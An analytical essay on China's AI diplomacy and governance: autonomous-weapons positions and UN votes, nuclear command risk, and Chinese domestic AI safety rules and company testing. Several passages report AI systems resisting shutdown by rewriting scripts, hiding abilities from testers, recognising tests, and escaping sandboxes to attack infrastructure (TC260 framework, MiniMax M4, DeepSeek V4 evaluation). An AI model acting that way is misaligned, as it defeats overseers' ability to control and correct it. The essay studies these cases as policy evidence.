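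Praise from the United States is more valuable to China than praise from WAICO's members, because the United States is its main rival. But the United States is mostly recognising China's power. Trump's remark about a special responsibility for peace applied equally to Russia, which was in the fifth year of its invasion of Ukraine, so the description evidently does not require a country to be at peace. American policy on technology also remained hostile. The US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

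In his Shanghai speech in July, Xi had said that a responsible major country provides things that benefit others. In Shenzhen he went further, telling Trump and Putin that "major countries shoulder special responsibilities" and that the three should set a good example and establish ways to prevent and manage crises. He was asking for restraint as well as generosity. The commitment is vague, but other governments can quote it if China stops answering calls in a crisis.

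A dialogue with the United States fits less well with what China tells developing countries. Chinese diplomats defend sovereign equality, but talks between two states exclude the other 191 members of the UN. China can fairly reply that the two countries build most of the leading models and that an emergency channel could not include every country. That reply becomes weaker if the two governments begin to use the dialogue to set rules for AI. A government in Africa or Latin America could then complain about an exclusive club, much as China does about the G7.

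China does not ask for equal treatment on nuclear weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that it has long resisted American efforts to bring it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In Shenzhen, China accepted a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks for the first time, but Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Xi also called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons, which requires no concession from China while the United States and Russia have no intention of giving theirs up.

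China's argument about the size of its arsenal is reasonable for limits on warheads, since an equal cap would either let China build many more or require deep cuts from the others first. The argument does not work for AI in NC3, because the danger from a false alarm does not depend much on how many warheads a country owns. A mistaken launch of ten Chinese missiles could kill millions of people and start a nuclear war, just as ten American ones could. The danger may even be greater with a smaller force if its commanders hurry because they fear losing it. China therefore has as much reason as the United States to explain how people, and not only models, would check a warning before it reached Xi.

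## Autonomous weapons and declarations on military AI

China's promise on nuclear weapons covers a decision that hardly any government would give to a machine. Conventional weapons are a harder case, because armies already use software to find targets. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule.

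In April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. No other permanent member of the Security Council had gone that far. But the delegation stressed that the ban should cover only use, so a country could still develop, build and store the weapons, and others would have to trust it not to use them. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out that the Chinese air force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The contest was consistent with a ban that covered only use.

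### What China would ban

China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. It kept them in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposes prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. This distinction would apply to weapons such as a loitering drone, which circles over an area until its software recognises something that looks like a tank, then dives into it and explodes. An operator can call the drone back, but nobody has to approve the target.

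| Feature | Meaning in China's paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not, because the operator can step in |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it looks only for tanks |
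| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No, if its software stays fixed |

The drone clearly has only one of the features. China suggests a treaty banning weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so the drone would stay legal even though its software chose the target. It would count as acceptable if people could suspend it "at any time" and it complied with the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable weapons.

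If the enemy then jams the radio link, the operator can no longer recall the drone, so strictly speaking it is no longer acceptable. But it still doesn't kill indiscriminately or learn by itself, so it isn't clearly banned. This gap matters because armies want autonomous drones partly so they can keep attacking when the enemy jams their signals.

In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Gerald Mako calls China's line "remarkably narrow" and finds that it did not change through the 2025 talks. The criticism is fair, because the law of war already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, and a ban that applies only to weapons with this feature adds little. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that behaved unexpectedly. China would therefore give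 up almost nothing by accepting its own ban.

Chinese delegates disagree that the definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they argued that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States. Banning a weapon before anyone has it is reasonable, and China cites the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. That protocol prohibits using or transferring the lasers, but not developing them. China also argues that broad bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern.

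Many other governments also want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they differ from China on which to prohibit. Bruun and colleagues report growing support for prohibiting those that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war and placing limits on all others. India, Japan and Singapore, like China, want a weapon to meet several conditions at once before it counts as autonomous. These three countries require that it identify, select and engage targets, all of which the loitering drone does. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons. Most states wanted to drop it, and some warned that it could exempt weapons that injure people or damage property.

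### The 2021 paper and later statements

China does not seem to have replaced its December 2021 position paper on military AI, in which it asked major countries not to seek absolute military advantage. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a CCW meeting that November, still cites the position paper as a statement of China's proposals.

Later versions are mostly shorter. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) reduced the principles for military AI to a prudent and responsible approach with "agile governance", a "human-centered" approach with "AI for Good", and multilateralism. Outsiders could hardly prove that an army had broken any of these principles.

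In February 2026 Li Chijiang, of the foreign ministry's arms control department, addressed the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li said that weapons must always remain under human control and that countries should abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage". Li also said that China would not engage in an AI arms race and would "maintain policy transparency", a promise that outsiders can check more easily than the others.

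### What China signed and how it voted

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, whose declarations are not binding. China and the United States both endorsed the first declaration, a general call for responsible use, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and China was among the 50 that did not.

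The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, 80/57, called on CCW members to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, arranged three days of informal talks. Bruun and colleagues do not list China among the countries that opposed 80/58 or abstained, so China presumably voted for it.

| Text | Result | China | United States |
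|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Autonomous weapons resolution, December 2023 | 152 in favour | Abstained | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Autonomous weapons resolution, December 2024 | 166 in favour | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons resolution 80/57, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | No |
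| Military AI resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Apparently yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Autonomous weapons resolution, committee vote, October 2026 | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The October 2026 figure comes from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). It would be useful to know how China voted that month, because a yes vote would have ended its abstention just before governments decided whether to negotiate a treaty.

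### China's reasons, and some others

China officially says it is waiting on a treaty because governments must first agree on what they are regulating. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature" and calls the CCW the most appropriate forum. Requiring agreement on definitions first is sensible, but it also lets a country delay a treaty by continuing to disagree.

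China's abstention on resolution 80/57 is hard to reconcile with this position. The resolution directed work to the CCW, asked governments to finish the preparations that China said were necessary, and set no date for negotiations. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), published by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the resolution also noted the UN secretary-general's call to start negotiating a binding agreement. China may have objected to that passage or to the resolution's encouragement of further exchanges outside the CCW.

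China did not explain in its readout from A Coruña why it declined to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state newspaper Beijing Daily, offered reasons that Geopolitechs summarises. Jin thought that the principle of "responsible use" was vague, that the rules could entrench Western dominance, and that China needed room to develop its own military AI while it caught up. Jin also suggested that both China and the United States saw little value in a non-binding declaration.

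These reasons are not very consistent. A text with no force would leave China plenty of room to develop weapons, and China's own principles are at least as vague as "responsible use". Jin's remark about catching up is the most informative because it describes an interest in avoiding limits. But it is a journalist's explanation, and the government may have had other reasons.

This record could mean that China prefers forums open to every country. Its apparent support for resolution 80/58 and its participation in the resulting talks fit that interpretation. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend those talks in June 2026. But China endorsed the declaration in The Hague, so the REAIM format alone cannot explain why it declined to endorse the next two.

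China's preference for the CCW fits even less well with its support for sovereign equality. The CCW has fewer members than the General Assembly and gives China a veto, while a majority in the General Assembly can outvote it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the exclusion of non-members caused a protest at the CCW's November 2026 conference, where Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. China can answer that a treaty would achieve little without the main military powers, which the CCW includes, and that most states still preferred the CCW in 2025. This answer has force, but it gives more weight to states' power than to their equality.

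The table gives little support to another possible explanation, that China copies the United States to avoid accepting limits its rival has refused. Of the six texts on which both countries' positions are known, they took the same position on only two, in The Hague and A Coruña. China declined the Seoul text after the United States had accepted it, and apparently supported 80/58 when the United States opposed it. Rivalry may still make China more cautious.

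China's wish to protect its armed forces' freedom of action explains more of its choices. It accepted a general declaration and a resolution that arranged talks, but declined the more detailed Seoul text and abstained on a resolution that pointed towards a treaty. The same motive would explain why it abstained on resolution 80/23, about AI in nuclear command. It is less clear whether the motive explains China's position on the A Coruña declaration, which was not binding either.

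### The treaty talks of autumn 2026

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted its report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text defined these weapons and was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. China did not block the report. Agreement on a definition met part of the condition China had set a year earlier, which gave it a chance to show that it meant what it said about mature conditions.

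The full conference met from 16 to 20 November. A much-discussed proposal called for governments to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and seven countries wanted to finish within a year. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the United States also helped to weaken the text. After an all-night session, governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. They gave themselves until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

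Bot Mutiny, summarising a Guardian report, lists China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. If this is accurate, China became more open to a treaty once governments had agreed on a definition, as it had said it would. That would show consistency, but the evidence is thin because the summary mentions China only in a sentence shared with other countries, and does not include China's words or any conditions it attached. China also risked little by supporting a protocol that Russia was certain to prevent.

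China's position on the weapons themselves has been consistent since 2018, but also convenient. The next two years will test it better if the other governments propose limits on weapons like the recallable drone. China would then have to either accept a limit on a weapon its armed forces might want or cite its five features to oppose the limit.

### What the armed forces are building

China's government is open about its interest in military AI. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the readout from A Coruña said that China would "advance military intelligentization", meaning the use of AI throughout its armed forces. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University studied 343 AI-related contracts from the Chinese military and state arms companies and found that autonomous vehicles were among the main purchases.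 At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the military displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones.

This evidence shows that China is investing in autonomy, but it reveals little about whether a person or the weapon would choose the targets. A contract for an autonomous vehicle may pay for navigation, and a drone displayed in a parade may need a remote pilot. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record. The contracts are also several years old, and the military does not publish its most sensitive ones.

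Nobody has shown that China has broken its word on autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence of restraint, because its proposed ban would permit nearly everything it is known to be building. Its broader promise that weapons will "always remain under human control" is stricter, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what Chinese commanders are allowed to leave to software. A treaty China has joined requires it to review new weapons for compliance with the law of war, and according to the Lieber Institute article, it reveals very little about how it does so. Other major powers are also secretive about the weapons they are developing, but the United States has had a public directive since 2012 on how its officials must review and approve autonomous weapons, although the directive does not ban them. China could keep its promise of "policy transparency" by publishing an equivalent, which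 it does not appear to have done.

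## AI safety rules inside China

Outsiders can learn far more about how China regulates civilian AI than about what its army builds, because regulators publish their rules and some companies publish test results. China has promised internationally to keep AI under human control, and in the Bletchley Declaration it agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. It has detailed, binding domestic rules on what AI services may tell the public, but for catastrophic risks it has so far relied on official advice and voluntary action by companies.

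In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng arranges Chinese AI policy in layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Ng works for Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that has run some of the most detailed safety tests of Chinese models.

### What the law requires

A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must follow interim measures that took effect in August 2023. If the service could influence public opinion, the company has to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC can warn a company that breaks the rules, order it to fix the problem or, in serious cases, suspend the service.

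Companies use a technical standard to prepare for registration. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, a company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover every language and type of content the service supports. The standard lists 31 risks, some of which would be familiar in any country. Violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity, are at the top of the list.

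Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-made text, pictures, sound and video, both visibly and with a hidden marker in the file. The rule addresses fraud and deception. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so if the report is accurate, the regulator was willing to act against one of China's largest technology companies. But the report comes from a small news site and is weak evidence of how often the CAC enforces the rule.

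The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its AI article commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening the monitoring of risks. The article gives duties only to the state, so companies cannot violate it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article adds no legal requirements.

Victims of harmful AI can also sue. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). Under the official commentary, developers and providers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the court treats robots more strictly than software. A developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen might therefore have to pay damages,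 but only after the harm has occurred.

China may pass more laws on AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports from early November, describes plans for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses of AI, and for safety standards covering every stage from development to deployment. The reports gave no dates for the legislation or the standards.

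### Advice from a standards committee

The most explicit Chinese texts on loss of control come from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance. It published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that version 2.0 was not binding but might show which standards and regulations would come next. That version sorted AI risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also called for a national safety assessment system, although the Carnegie Endowment noted that the science of measuring such risks is immature everywhere.

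TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more explicit about dangerous behaviour. It describes reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real computer systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may lose control of the speed and direction of this process. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control.

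The same text, a technical guide for China's own engineers, calls innovation the "first priority". The safety risks it lists include models that resist shutdown and foreign export controls, which could cut off supplies of chips and software. Those controls are also China's main diplomatic complaint about AI.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework. But its advice can be hard to refuse when a regulator decides whether a company may launch its product. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company, in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A court might also treat a company's failure to follow the framework as a sign of fault.

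Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI because the yearly framework revisions keep it influential at little risk. Binding rules on frontier models would also need officials who could check compliance, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the bodies with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate such models.

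### What developers must do about frontier risks

As of late 2026, no published Chinese regulation appears to require developers to test a model for loss of control, or for its ability to help with biological or cyber attacks, before releasing it. None appears to require them to publish the results of such tests either. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has a way to hold back powerful models. The CAC can refuse to register a service, and it may ask about dangerous abilities in private, but the published test is mainly about content. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal experiments.

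That exemption matters because a model can cause trouble before anyone releases it. The start-up MiniMax reported that during evaluations and training, its M4 model had chained together software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax strengthened its defences, restricted some abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. MiniMax's disclosure was useful, and no known rule required it.

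The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement either, since the testing process that began under a June 2026 executive order is voluntary. But a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million.

Chinese companies have also made their own promises. The China AI Safety and Development Association collected some of these at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The association had launched five months earlier on the sidelines of the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. It brings Chinese experts together, deals with foreign institutes and holds events, but it does not license models or punish companies. At its session in Shanghai, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, Concordia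 AI's *Special Edition* reported.

The pledges had a poor start. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was missing from the renewed commitments and that no Chinese signatory of the separate 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did better, publishing a plan for managing frontier risks along with test results.

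| Measure | Main risk | Who enforces it | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Unacceptable content | CAC | Warning, correction or suspension |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Deception | Mainly the CAC | Sanctions on the service |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | AI risks in general | Nobody, since companies have no duties under it | Nothing |
| TC260's frameworks, 2024–26 | Many, including loss of control | Nobody directly | No penalty, though regulators may take note |
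| Safety association's pledges, 2025 | Frontier risks, among others | The companies themselves | Bad publicity at most |

### DeepSeek's test and its new policy

By the end of 2026, companies were taking more care with their strongest models. Z.ai (Zhipu) delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model had found flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public. Z.ai also offered to use a model to scan open-source projects for bugs. An earlier version had already helped Hugging Face investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after American models refused.

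DeepSeek went further and paid for an outside assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. The testers compared the model with its predecessor, two Chinese rivals and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, with and without guardrails, the extra protections a company can place around a model.

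The model was less dangerous than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat the human baseline on some biological tests. When the testers gave it a chance to avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

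The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers kept adapting their prompts, and guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without DeepSeek's guardrails, so the scores without guardrails are the relevant ones for open release. Those scores may still overstate the model's safety, because the testers worked through an online interface and did not retrain the model to remove its refusals. The 40% figure is also uncertain, because the model often recognised that it was taking a shutdown test and might behave differently outside one.

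DeepSeek released a risk policy on 3 December 2026, a week after Concordia published its results. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers. L1 models are weaker in the relevant area than the best existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish them once they pass the normal safety assessment. L2 models match or beat the best open-weight models but fall short of the frontier, and L3 models reach it. A new ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights for L2 and L3 models.

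*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every model without the guardrails of its online service before open-sourcing it, which is a real strength of the policy. But the tiers measure a model against its competitors rather than a fixed level of danger. If Moonshot publishes a model that can help design a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls into L1. DeepSeek could argue that withholding the weaker model would then protect nobody, but every laboratory can use that argument, and each release raises the level at which the next one needs special approval. The committee's members come mostly from DeepSeek's own departments, and 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

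Ma's article in the state newspaper Global Times quotes a Chinese academic who treats the new restrictions as proof of Chinese companies' "responsibility". Other motives are at least as likely. DeepSeek may have been preparing for European law, since its four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, and "systemic risk" is the EU's legal term. Withholding weights can also bring in revenue.

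Concordia AI's wider monitoring is less reassuring than DeepSeek's policy. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Xi on loss of control

Xi spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*) in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. Writing for DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known mention of the danger in relation to AI specifically. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised it in relation to future technologies in general. Arcesati finds the phrase more interesting than the more familiar promise of "controllability", which can mean political control, cybersecurity or simply a preference for Chinese technology.

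Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks". Arcesati thinks this could show a growing worry that flaws in a model's design will make it behave unpredictably. But Arcesati is not sure that China's leaders fear misaligned AI the way international safety researchers do. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power.

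TC260's frameworks use the same two Chinese terms as Xi's phrase, and the category of secondary risks was already in version 2.0, ten months before he spoke. In version 3.0, inherent risks include biased data and ordinary factual mistakes as well as models that deceive their testers. Secondary risks include AI's effects on society and the environment as well as AI escaping human control. Xi was probably using the regulators' standard vocabulary, so the phrase covers loss of control but doesn't show how much he worries about it. The explicit mention of *shikong* is better evidence of his concern.

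Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it in passing, but Xi gave it a prominent place in his speech and called for an early warning system. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributes it to China's technical progress. When Chinese models lagged, officials thought the dangers of the most advanced models were remote. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Lu argues, China must engage with concerns that other countries share, as well as show what its technology can do, to be a credible global leader. Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

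The timing supports this specific version of the argument that a claimed identity shapes behaviour, but it also fits a simpler explanation, which is that a model that can break into computers threatens China whether or not foreigners are watching. Xi's January remarks to the Politburo suggest that the worry was not expressed only for a foreign audience. Yet the change has been uneven. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

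By November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* was using stronger language, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Matt Sheehan's view that no equally authoritative Chinese outlet had described the danger so strongly. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown. When American AI executives called for one in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). A country can accept the danger and still distrust a proposal from competitors who are ahead, but China did not respond with its own proposal for when developers should stop.

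### Did the rules or the promises come first?

China's main binding rules on AI came before the 2023 Initiative. Ren records that China issued ethical norms for AI in 2021 and the generative AI measures in August 2023, two months before the Initiative. Chinese regulators had their own reasons to act, and diplomats could later present the rules as a contribution to the world. Officials now describe technical standards in the same way. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that China turned its industrial practices into "global public goods" by leading work on those standards, including 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

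For frontier risks, the order is often reversed. The safety association was set up after other governments' institutes and debuted at a foreign summit. In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, TC260 included the same four items in its principle on loss of control. However, Xi was addressing Chinese officials as well as foreign guests, and the officials might have responded the same way to a private speech.

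Chinese officials have also cited an international statement at home as a reason to act. Xinhua's official notice *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that TC260 issued the first two frameworks to implement the 2023 Initiative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted the same link when the first one appeared. This is the clearest sign that statements meant for foreigners had some influence on domestic regulators. The evidence is modest, because Chinese agencies gain authority by citing Xi's initiatives, and this one was broad enough to justify almost any safety document. The two frameworks are also only advisory. For version 3.0, the notice gave new trends in AI and new safety challenges as the reasons.

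Political control explains the binding rules better than responsibility to other countries does. It explains why registration depends on a service's influence over public opinion, why unreleased models are exempt, and why threats to national unity come first in the list of risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that regulators still focused on content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that laboratories treated safety largely as a matter of compliance. Companies must update their test questions about content every month, but no comparable rule sets how often they must check whether a model would resist being switched off.

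Political control does not fully explain these rules, though. Labels help censors trace a video, but they also protect people from fraud, and TC260 had no need to discuss shutdown resistance if it cared only about dissent. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety group and directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The system built for censorship could also serve other purposes. Because the CAC already decides which services may launch, it could add tests for hacking, biological misuse and shutdown resistance to the registration process without waiting for a new law, if it could find enough people able to judge the results.
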